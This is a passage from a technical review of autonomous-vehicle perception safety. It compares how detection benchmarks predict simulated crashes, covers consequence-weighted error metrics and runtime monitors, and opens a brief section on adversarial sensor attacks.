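| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading errors | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. For the two displacement measures, the researchers ran the planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measured how far apart the two paths were.

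These high correlations are strong evidence that accuracy matters for safety. The square of 0.903 is 0.82, so average precision accounts for about four fifths of the variation in collisions among the sixteen detectors. Offline measures such as average precision also take only about four minutes per model to compute, while the simulated drives take three days.

However, the study tested only sixteen models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.805 correlation runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.93, so the ranking of the measures could easily change if the study were repeated. Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline measures from recordings of the same drives that produced the collisions, so a developer with a separate test set should expect a weaker correlation. They used one planner throughout and warn that others may depend on different cues. Because only the detector varied, the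 experiment measures the benefit of a better model but does not show how much a better planner or a fallback would have helped.

### What happens near the ceiling

Schreier and colleagues included half-trained models on purpose, to get a wide range of quality. A team choosing between finished models near the accuracy ceiling has a much narrower range to choose from. A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If r is the original correlation and u is the new spread in accuracy as a fraction of the old, the new correlation is

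r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

The formula follows from splitting the variance of the driving scores. If that variance is set at 1 and r = 0.805, differences in average precision account for r², or 0.648, and everything else, including chance, accounts for 0.352. If the spread in accuracy shrinks to a quarter, its contribution shrinks to a sixteenth, or 0.0405, while the 0.352 stays the same. Accuracy then accounts for 0.0405 out of 0.3925, about 10% of the variance. The correlation is the square root of that share, or 0.32.

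If accuracy and driving score are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.805 between them means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen models has the higher driving score about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.32, this falls to about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

This illustration assumes a linear relation whose slope and scatter stay the same near the ceiling, so an extra point of average precision still improves driving as much as it did before. A low correlation among top models is therefore evidence that a small benchmark lead is a poor reason for choosing a model, but not that further accuracy is useless. The middle claim, that work on the system achieves more near the ceiling, requires that either the slope flattens or each further point of accuracy costs more. The rising cost of data and labels supports the second possibility, but these experiments don't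 test whether the slope flattens.

Published results for complete driving models show a similar pattern. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' scores on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is an offline test that checks planned paths for collisions and other faults, and Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on NAVSIM's measure of avoiding collisions, and the rank correlation between this measure and the closed-loop driving score was only 0.45. Scores for progress along the route varied more, from 78.7 to 91.3, and their correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.83. The correlation for NAVSIM's combined score was 0.90.

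Wang and colleagues attribute the weak correlation for collisions to a ceiling effect, but one model, SafeDrive, has a large influence on it. SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight models but only the fifth-best driving score, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.67. They attribute its low rank to penalties for slow driving, although the scoring protocol they say they use for this comparison reports slow driving separately. The driving score also rewards finishing the route, so a cautious model can lose points without being less safe. Repeated runs of one model differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking.

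### Detectors and whole driving policies

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found weaker links between offline and closed-loop results. They tested driving policies, networks that convert sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. They made 82 variants of one design, TransFuser, by changing the network's size, sensors and length of training, and by randomly switching off parts of it. All 82 drove the same 36 routes as the sixteen detectors. Earlier work had recommended two offline measures that count how often the policy's steering differs substantially from an expert's. These correlated with driving score at 0.22 and 0.56.

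Both studies used the same routes, and Aich and colleagues also deliberately widened the range of quality, so neither factor explains the difference. Part of the difference probably comes from what the offline measures compare. A detector's output has one right answer, which is where the objects are, but a policy may have several good options, such as merging left or right. Two paths equally far from the expert's get the same error even if one leads into another car.

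The test data differ as well. Aich and colleagues scored their policies on recordings of an expert's driving, while Schreier and colleagues scored each detector on its own drives, including whatever scenes its mistakes had led to. A policy that drifts out of position soon receives images unlike any in the expert recordings, and its next errors may be larger. In *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025), a model made 100% of the intended progress in open-loop tests at two junctions. In closed-loop tests, it made 76% when going straight on and 45% when turning right.

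Offline results can be a good guide to closed-loop driving when models differ only in scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, describes a series of models with the same simple design and increasing amounts of training computation. As computation increased, closed-loop failures fell along a power law, much as offline errors did. The TransFuser variants also shared a basic design, but they differed in sensors and in how much of the network was switched off, so two of them could have the same average error and fail in different places.

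Aich and colleagues developed an error measure that gives more weight to errors made when the driving policy was unsure. Its correlation with driving score was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. They estimated the policy's uncertainty by running it several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. An ensemble of models gave better estimates and raised the correlation to 0.80. Their method also tunes the weights given to different kinds of error, which may account for some of the gain.

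Many collisions by end-to-end planners would still happen with perfect detection. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that 10.6% to 20.7% of these planners' collisions involved an object the planner had not detected, while 71% to 85% involved objects it had detected. Some of the second group may still be perception failures, since a planner can detect an object but misjudge its position or speed. The choice of planner also matters. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that nine of sixteen textbook planners, using the perception of the driving model UniAD, drove better than UniAD's own learned planner.

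### Weighting errors by their consequences

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h with ten other vehicles nearby. Detector A misses one parked 50 metres ahead in the next lane. Detector B misses one 10 metres ahead in the same lane, moving at 20 km/h. Each detector finds nine of the ten vehicles, so both have a recall of 90%. The car doesn't need to react to the vehicle A missed, but it is closing at 30 km/h on the one B missed.

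Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express this difference as the braking needed to avoid the missed object. If that object keeps a constant speed, the formula is

a = Δv² / (2·(d − Δv·t))

where Δv is the closing speed, d the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For detector B, Δv is 8.3 metres per second and d is 10 metres, so the car must slow by 4.6 metres per second every second. Kaul and colleagues class anything above 4 as critical. If B misses the vehicle for another half second, the gap shrinks to 5.8 metres and the required braking rises above 10, which is roughly the limit of what a car can do. For false alarms, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for an object that isn't there. One such phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have cost the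 car 26 km/h.

They applied these measures to three detection and tracking pipelines on recorded drives, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds. Ranking the pipelines by number of errors sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by the errors' consequences. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

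A serious weakness of the measure is that its check for possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path. It could rate detector A's parked car 2.1, as if the car were in the way. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but say they are unsuitable for certifying safety.

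#### Comparing plans

An older approach measures how much an error would change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on human driving to predict a car's position over the next few seconds as a map of probabilities. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two maps, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Perfect detection gives zero. In the example, A's miss would hardly change the map, but B's would move the predicted position forward into the missed vehicle. Philion and colleagues also generated scenes on which their measure and the standard ones disagreed, and people agreed with theirs 79% of the time.

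People's judgement of which error looks worse is only indirect evidence about crashes. Schreier and colleagues tested simpler planner-based measures against simulated collisions. These measures correlated less closely with collisions than average precision did, even though they used the same planner that was driving the car. One possible reason is that displacement penalises a path that is too cautious as much as one that is too bold. A much simpler change, weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance, raised its correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. Its correlation with driving score fell, because the weighting favours defensive driving that completes less of the route.

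#### Scoring danger

For each missed object, *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines an estimate of how critical the object is, based on the time to a collision and the closest distance, with an estimate of how severe the injuries would be, based on accident statistics. The worst miss counts sixteen times and the next worst four times, so that many good detections cannot hide a serious miss. A further component covers lane detection. In one scene, the detector misses a car approaching from the left, and over 28 frames the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 scenarios that each contain an accident, mean recall is 0.95 but the mean combined safety score is 0.55.

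Recall and the safety score use different scales, so the gap between these averages means little by itself. The detections were simulated with a statistical model of a lidar detector, and Gamerdinger and colleagues did not test whether low scores are associated with more crashes. Their formula also rates any object that will pass within 3.5 metres as at least 95% critical, however far away it is now. Detector A's parked car would therefore rate almost as critical as the vehicle straight ahead.

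*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents better evidence for its measure, which checks whether a reported box covers the whole object as viewed from the car and is no farther away than the object really is. The measure therefore penalizes placing a truck a metre too far away more than placing it a metre too close. In the paper's simulations, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.699 with average precision, 0.806 with the nuScenes score, and 0.925 with the nuScenes score combined with the new measure.

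Two groups have found that a fairly simple adjustment makes detection scores better predictors of simulated collisions. This suggests that part of the apparent gap between accuracy and safety comes from how benchmarks define accuracy, which supports the case for continuing to improve the model. No such score is complete, though. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes deliberately chosen errors that leave perception scores almost perfect but still make a planner break driving rules.

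### Training the model on the system's goals

Developers can also use the consequences of errors to train the model. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, connected the Pix2Seq detector to a controller that drove a car in the CARLA simulator. They scored each drive on four rules: avoid collisions, keep a safe distance, don't brake needlessly, and keep moving when the road is clear. The penalty for a collision was proportional to the square of the car's speed. When a wrong box led to a violation, training adjusted the detector towards the correct box, with larger adjustments for worse violations. The method needs only the final scores, so the controller and simulator can be ordinary software.

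The researchers trained three versions of the detector in clear weather and tested them on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. The accuracy figures below are for clear weather, and "own lane" refers to the objects the rules take into account.

| Training goal | Violation score, clear | Violation score, fog | Accuracy, own lane | Accuracy, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes | 105.6 | 479.3 | 54% | 66% |
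| Few rule violations | 76.5 | 129.4 | 84% | 58% |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 78% | 68% |

In clear weather, the car drove more safely with the detector trained on the rules than with the one trained on accurate boxes, although the rules-trained detector was worse at recognising objects outside the car's lane. If fewer than about 21% of all objects were in the car's lane, the rules-trained detector was also less accurate overall, and the more dangerous model would have scored higher on an ordinary benchmark. This resembles the strong claim that a less accurate model can be safer, but both detectors ran in the same system.

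The detector trained on both goals fits this pattern less well. In clear weather it was more accurate than the first detector on both kinds of object, yet its violation score was almost the same. This may be due to chance, since Fan and colleagues report a single figure for each condition and trained on only about 17 minutes of simulated driving. They also designed the controller so that, under certain assumptions about traffic, it would commit no violations if it received perfect detections. Perception errors were therefore almost the only source of danger, and the same training would probably prevent a smaller share of accidents on a real road.

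Liao and colleagues changed the training objective of SparseDrive, a model that handles both perception and planning, to give more weight to the part of each object nearest the car. This simpler method requires neither a simulator nor a controller. The collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

This kind of training is hard to classify as improving either the model or the system. It improves the model and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but it requires system design first. Before Fan and colleagues could train the model, they had to decide what counts as harm and build a controller whose responses determine which errors matter. The trained model may also suit only that controller. If engineers replace the controller with one that brakes later or takes neighbouring lanes into account, different errors become dangerous and the model may need retraining.

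### What simulation cannot show

Simulators differ from roads in ways that may change the results. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA simplifies friction and momentum and leaves out potholes and brick surfaces. They repeated their comparison with small robot cars rather than full-sized ones. On short indoor-style courses with level ground, steady lighting, traffic lights and moving toys, their uncertainty-weighted error was again the best predictor of driving performance. On a longer route across an uneven pedestrian plaza, the ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted error did. A measure validated in one setting may therefore not be the best in another.

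Nearly all of this evidence is about driving, but *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested one system each for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue on corrupted inputs. Only some modules' uncertainty correlated strongly with errors in the final output, so an engineer cannot assume that every module's errors matter equally to the system.

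Simulated comparisons also depend on crashes being frequent enough to count. The 36 routes add up to about 54 km, so the sixteen detectors together drove less than 900 km. A car that has one collision in ten million hours would drive about 480 million km between collisions at an average of 48 km/h (30 mph). Sixteen such cars would almost certainly finish the experiment without a crash, so there would be no collisions to compare the detectors by. The correlation of 0.903 comes from models that crash often, and nobody knows whether it holds for models that rarely crash.

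A simulator also contains only the causes of failure that its developers built into it. A dark coat against a dark wall will make both the camera and its backup fail in simulation only if the software reproduces the coat's effect on each sensor. Engineers can use closed-loop tests to find common-cause failures in scenes they have thought of, but a low joint failure rate in simulation is weak evidence of a low one on the road.

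## Experiments that keep the model and change the system

The experiments in the previous section mostly varied the perception model and left the rest of the car unchanged. Other researchers have kept the model and changed what the system does with its output. Some fixed the tolerated risk and measured how much more useful the system became. Others counted how many of the model's errors a new component caught and how much correct output it threw away.

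### Estimating a leading vehicle's grip

A vehicle following another must leave enough room to stop if the leader brakes as hard as its grip on the road allows. A conventional controller assumes the best grip any road could offer. A perception model that estimates the actual grip would let the follower drive closer whenever the leader could not stop so abruptly. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, simulated four ways of using such an estimate. Underestimating the grip is the dangerous error, because the leader could then stop in a shorter distance than the gap allows for.

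The safe distance is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's:

d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, and b_F and b_L are their decelerations. The follower's reaction time is ρ, and a is its acceleration, if any, during that time. The leader's deceleration b_L equals the grip coefficient μ times 9.81 m/s², unless its brakes limit it to less. A negative result counts as zero.

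Suppose both vehicles drive at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds before it brakes. The paper does not state how hard the follower brakes, but 6.4 m/s² reproduces its worst-case averages. The follower then travels about 2 metres before braking and 30.1 metres while braking, for a total of 32.1 metres. With μ at 1.1, the highest value in the simulation, the leader stops in 17.5 metres, so the safe distance is 14.6 metres. If the follower could safely assume a μ of 0.9, the leader would need 21.4 metres to stop and the safe distance would fall to 10.7 metres.

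The four designs combine two choices. The model passes on either a single value with the chance that the value is too low, or a full probability distribution. The tolerance for that chance is either fixed or dependent on the situation. In the simulation, the situation-dependent tolerance was one in 100,000 while a driver supervised the vehicle and one in a million otherwise.

A numerical example shows why the full distribution helps. Suppose the model estimates μ at 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the tolerance is one in a million. For a normal distribution, that tolerance requires a margin of 4.75 standard deviations, so a system with the full distribution assumes 0.895. A system with a single value has to add a margin chosen in advance, say 0.15, so it assumes 0.95. If rain raises the standard deviation to 0.05, the required margin grows to 0.24. The fixed margin is then too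 small, so the single-value system discards the estimate and assumes 1.1. The other system assumes 1.04 and still gets some benefit from the estimate.

Groß and colleagues averaged the safe distance over speeds from 60 to 80 km/h and a typical mix of dry roads, rain, snow and ice.

| Design | Average distance, reaction time 0.1 s | Average distance, reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the best grip | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
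| One uncertainty figure, set during design | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Single value, fixed tolerance | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Single value, situation-dependent tolerance | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Full distribution, fixed tolerance | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Full distribution, situation-dependent tolerance | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best design saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, because the grip estimate affects only the leader's part of the formula. That is 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. Compared with the single-value design, passing on the full distribution saves about 2 metres, and the situation-dependent tolerance saves another 0.3 metres.

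All of these gains depend on the quality of the model. In the 70 km/h example, with an estimate of 0.80 and a tolerance of one in a million, the full-distribution design allows a distance of 10.6 metres if the standard deviation is 0.02 and 13.5 metres if it is 0.05. At 0.10 it allows 14.6 metres, the same as with no model. Groß and colleagues also found in their sensitivity analysis that very precise models shortened the distance a great deal, almost regardless of the tolerance, while imprecise ones gave no benefit under strict tolerances. The situation-dependent tolerance helped most when the model was imprecise. In this example, a team whose model has stopped improving can still shorten the distance by 2 metres by changing what the model passes on, provided the model is already good.

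However, the study used a simulated estimator instead of a trained model. The estimator drew its errors from exactly the distribution it reported, so its reported uncertainty was always correct. If a real model reported a standard deviation of 0.02 when the true figure was 0.03, the margin of 0.095 would cover only 3.2 standard deviations. The chance of an estimate being too low would then be about one in 1,300 instead of one in a million. Testers would need millions of independent estimates to confirm the claimed rate directly. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat consecutive estimates, which are likely to be wrong together.

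### Lowering the threshold on poor images

Designers can change the detection threshold without retraining, so it is as much a part of the system as of the model. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) made the threshold depend on the quality of each image. When an image is dark or dirty, the detector is meant to report people at lower confidence instead of shutting down.

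The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, computed simple properties of every training image, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. They then trained a normalising flow, a small invertible network that learns how common each combination of properties is. For a new image, it gives a log-likelihood L, which is high if the image resembles the training images in quality. The threshold follows from

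threshold = ½·tanh(0.15·(L − 33)) + ½, with a maximum of 0.7

Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the threshold falls from 0.7 towards zero as quality worsens. The threshold is 0.50 at L = 33, 0.18 at L = 28 and 0.05 at L = 23.

In a small trial with five images, L fell when the researchers added darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or the distortion from a faulty shutter. They repeated the trial with features from ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise objects, and could not reliably detect any of the six. Such features largely represent the content of an image rather than its quality.

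For the main experiment, Kees and colleagues trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and DETR, to find pedestrians in BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving images from the United States. They compared the adjustable threshold with a fixed one of 0.7. The figures are averages per image.

| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adjusted | Precision, fixed | Precision, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
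| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

The same change is a good trade-off for YOLOv11 but not for DETR. If these averages held for a pool of 1,000 pedestrians, YOLOv11 would find 46 more, and its false alarms would rise from about 2 to 8. DETR would find 22 more, and its false alarms would rise from about 1,050 to 1,170. These counts are rough because averages per image do not convert exactly into totals, but that imprecision is too small to explain the difference between the detectors.

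At 10 frames a second, one false alarm per 1,000 frames amounts to 36 an hour. Tracking removes the isolated ones, but a litter bin that looks like a child may cause a false alarm in every frame until the car has passed it. A car that only slows slightly for a doubtful report can tolerate such alarms far better than one that brakes fully. Kees and colleagues point out that another sensor can verify a reported pedestrian, whereas a miss goes unnoticed. Lowering the threshold therefore makes most sense in a system with such a sensor.

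Kees and colleagues do not report results for a fixed threshold of 0.5, an important comparison because it would also have raised recall and lowered precision. An L of 33 is roughly the median for the training images, so about half of all ordinary images get a threshold below 0.5. Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with image quality. In favour of their method, recall at the fixed threshold they tested was lowest on poor images, where most of the improvement occurred. YOLOv11 also had few false alarms on those images, which left room for a lower threshold.

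A quality score for the whole image also misses local problems. A sharp, well-lit picture of a street may include a woman in a dark coat against a dark wall, and the threshold would stay at 0.7. Kees and colleagues plan to score individual regions next. A completely ruined image lowers the threshold so far that the detector always reports a person, and the car never moves off.

### Types of runtime monitor

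The image-quality score is one kind of runtime monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and classifies monitors outside the model by the data they read.

| Data | Example of a check | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Compare noise and lighting with the training images | Finds sensor faults and bad weather | Overlooks errors on ordinary-looking images |
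| Internal activations | Compare activity in one layer with activity recorded during training | Reflects how this particular model interprets the image | Nobody has a general rule for choosing the layer |
| Output | Flag an object that keeps appearing and disappearing | Simple, and uses what the planner receives | A steady miss produces nothing to flag |
| Another sensor | Compare detected objects with lidar points | Can reveal missed or misplaced objects | Cannot check purely visual facts, such as what a sign means |

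Developers can also train the model itself to report its uncertainty or refuse to answer. Training perception and monitoring together can improve performance, but any change to the monitoring then requires retraining the whole model. A different team can build a separate monitor, which reduces the chance that the model and monitor share a design mistake.

A monitor improves safety only if the system can respond safely to its alarms. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies don't address what the system should do after an alarm. Handing control to a person is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Milder responses include cleaning up the image, switching to a backup sensor, and replacing a doubtful "car" or "truck" label with the broader class "vehicle". Their survey also describes a test of a complete system for a taxiing aircraft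 steered by a neural network. Four combined monitors and a way to stop the aircraft prevented every case in an experimental dataset where the network would have steered it off the runway.

Researchers need to score both the errors a monitor catches and the interruptions it causes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for this. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to unnecessary alarms. Each situation can have its own weight, so that missing a nearby pedestrian counts for more than missing a distant one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used this framework to score a monitor built from fuzzy rules, because ordinary accuracy measures treat every misperception as equally hazardous.

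### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors check for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones unlike the training data. Their designers assume that a model is reliable on familiar images and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs, giving 54 scenarios, and used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector. For images of objects the network had never learned, which are the easiest case, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

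One of their examples shows why. A network classified 93.7% of small test pictures correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, the network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened pictures catches the 196 errors but misses the other 63, and it also rejects 804 correct answers. In operation, unfamiliar images are usually much rarer. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 are brightened, the network makes about 64 errors, and the perfect detector catches 2 of them.

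Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and found that doing so changed the rankings of six common monitors. They also found a small improvement that takes almost no extra effort. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including the few that the model gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the average share of errors caught by one monitor from 75% to 77%, while its average precision stayed at 68%. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), had already found that monitors built from training data tended to do no better than a random one.

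#### A test on runway images

A recent test on a safety-critical task gives similar results. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small YOLOv5 detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They then added three monitors without changing the detector:

- an operating-domain monitor, which uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is within the permitted approach path;
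- an unfamiliar-image monitor, which checks brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and a measure of visual complexity against the training images;
- an activation monitor, which records the range of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections and rejects anything outside it.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An output counted as wrong if it contained any miss or false alarm under a strict 70% overlap requirement. The table gives shares of all test images.

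| Monitors | Wrong output, rejected | Wrong output, accepted | Correct output, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the wrong outputs, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. They caught wrong outputs on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. Among the images they accepted, 17.7% had wrong outputs, compared with 20.2% of all images without monitoring. The operating-domain and unfamiliar-image monitors did hardly better than random rejection. The activation monitor did clearly better, catching 4.0% where random rejection would have caught 2.1%.

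Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would show much the same pattern. Comparison with chance is a slightly unfair test of the operating-domain monitor, however, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach path whether or not the detector gets them right.

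In a second test, the researchers corrupted the images with fog, blur, noise and other effects. The unfamiliar-image monitor now caught nearly all errors for several of these effects, largely by rejecting nearly every image. With the mildest level of noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the monitor rejected 99.8% of all images, including every one the detector got wrong. Rejecting so many may be acceptable if noise is rare and the pilot can land without the camera. The activation monitor failed under heavy noise, catching errors on 4.7% of images when the detector was wrong on 81.6%. It uses the detector's own internal values, so whatever disturbs the detector can also disturb the monitor. This is a common-cause failure, the same problem that makes a second camera a poor backup.

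Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors interrupt the system too often for safety-critical use. They tested simple versions of each monitor on one small detector, so better designs may perform better. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor trained directly to predict when a detector has missed a safety-critical object. The monitor also uses a separate, general-purpose vision model to catch failures in which the detector's internal activity looks normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that a landing model relies on are present. If they are missing, the system discards the model's estimate, even if the image looks ordinary and the model is confident.

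### Monitors with and without learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive the world or to choose a response, and "unassuredly guarded" if the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception. They argue that engineers can justify very strong safety claims only for assuredly guarded systems.

Testing alone cannot show that a guard's failure rate is very low, so such a claim also needs an analysis of how the guard works. If a guard compares the distance measured by a radar with the car's stopping distance, engineers can specify what the radar must measure, analyse how it fails, and check the rule for every combination of speed and distance. They cannot do the same for a network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like. Proving the guard's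 rules correct doesn't help if its list of obstacles comes from such a network.

In the design by Groß and colleagues, the rule that selects a grip value is simple enough to prove correct, but the uncertainty it uses comes from a learned model, so the complete design belongs to the second class. The operating-domain monitor on the landing aircraft can belong to the first class because it applies fixed rules to position and attitude. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors of this type. Engineers can prove that the monitor detects an aircraft outside the approach path, but in the experiment, whether the aircraft was outside that path gave little indication of whether the detector had found the runway.

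A provable monitor is most useful when it measures something close to the harm. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. The robot can stop for every obstacle and still do its job, but a car that did so would be nearly useless in traffic. A car generally needs learned perception to tell a person from another moving vehicle.

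Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of a shared road. For cars, they propose several simple guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might work in dense traffic, while on a motorway a camera with conventional image processing could look further ahead and slow the car. A separate component would recognise the conditions and select the guard, and engineers would have to assure that component too.

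They also give an example in which an additional, learned guard could spare the car a hard stop. In it, the main software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A learned guard that also treated the object as an unknown obstruction could make the car change lanes earlier.

### When the model improves

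A safety monitor's coverage, meaning the share of crashes it prevents, depends on which hazards the driving software creates. As the software learns to avoid some kinds of hazard, those that remain may increasingly be ones the monitor cannot handle. A manufacturer therefore can't reliably estimate a new version's crash rate by multiplying its rate of hazardous situations by the monitor failure rate measured with an earlier version, a shortcut that Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

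This hypothetical example shows how this can happen. The monitor prevents 90% of crashes with obstacles ahead but only 10% of crashes with vehicles approaching from the side. All counts are for the same distance driven.

| Version of the driving software | Hazards ahead | Hazards from the side | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 100 | 26 | 74% |
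| Better with obstacles ahead | 10 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 37% |
| The same, but bolder at junctions | 10 | 30 | 40 | 28 | 30% |

In the second row, coverage falls by half but the car still becomes safer, so falling coverage alone is no reason to stop improving the software. In the third row, the car has far fewer crashes than the original when the software runs alone, but more when both versions have their monitor. This can happen only if the software gets worse at some kind of hazard while reducing its total number of crashes. An overall accuracy score could easily hide such a change.

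Terrosi and colleagues looked for these effects in a driving simulator. A single neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to detect imminent collisions and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at several stages of training and let each version drive the same routes without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, because an early false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation.

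In the experiment, further training of the network could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases it made the network's own driving safer but the whole car less safe. This happened even though the monitor used a different sensor from the network, as good practice recommends. The experiment shows that such "nasty surprises" can occur, but it gives little indication of how common they are on real roads, because the simulated car was primitive and the network was at an early stage of training and crashed often. The method also excludes accidents caused by the monitor itself, such as a rear-end collision after needless hard braking. Improved software might make these accidents more frequent if it learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that triggered the monitor.

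No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature driving system. The runway tests offer only indirect evidence, because Dario and colleagues used one version of their detector throughout. Until someone repeats the experiment, a manufacturer cannot safely assume that a monitor's coverage will stay the same from one software version to the next. Measuring the coverage again takes more driving with each improvement, because hazardous situations become rarer.

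## Attack experiments: fooling the model and endangering the vehicle

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a sensor records, made so that a perception model gives a wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor measure of how a model handles such inputs, so even a model at its accuracy ceiling can be easy to fool. Suppose a model fails on one street scene in a billion. A car would almost never meet that scene by chance, and no benchmark would include it. But an attacker who can find the scene and recreate it at a junction can expose every passing car to it.

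Researchers usually report an attack's success at the model level, as the share of images the model gets wrong. Success at the system level is the share of drives that end in a crash or a traffic violation. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that success at the model level does not guarantee success at the system level. An attack that hides an object in most images may still leave the car enough detections to brake in time.

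### Stop signs that the model misses and the car obeys

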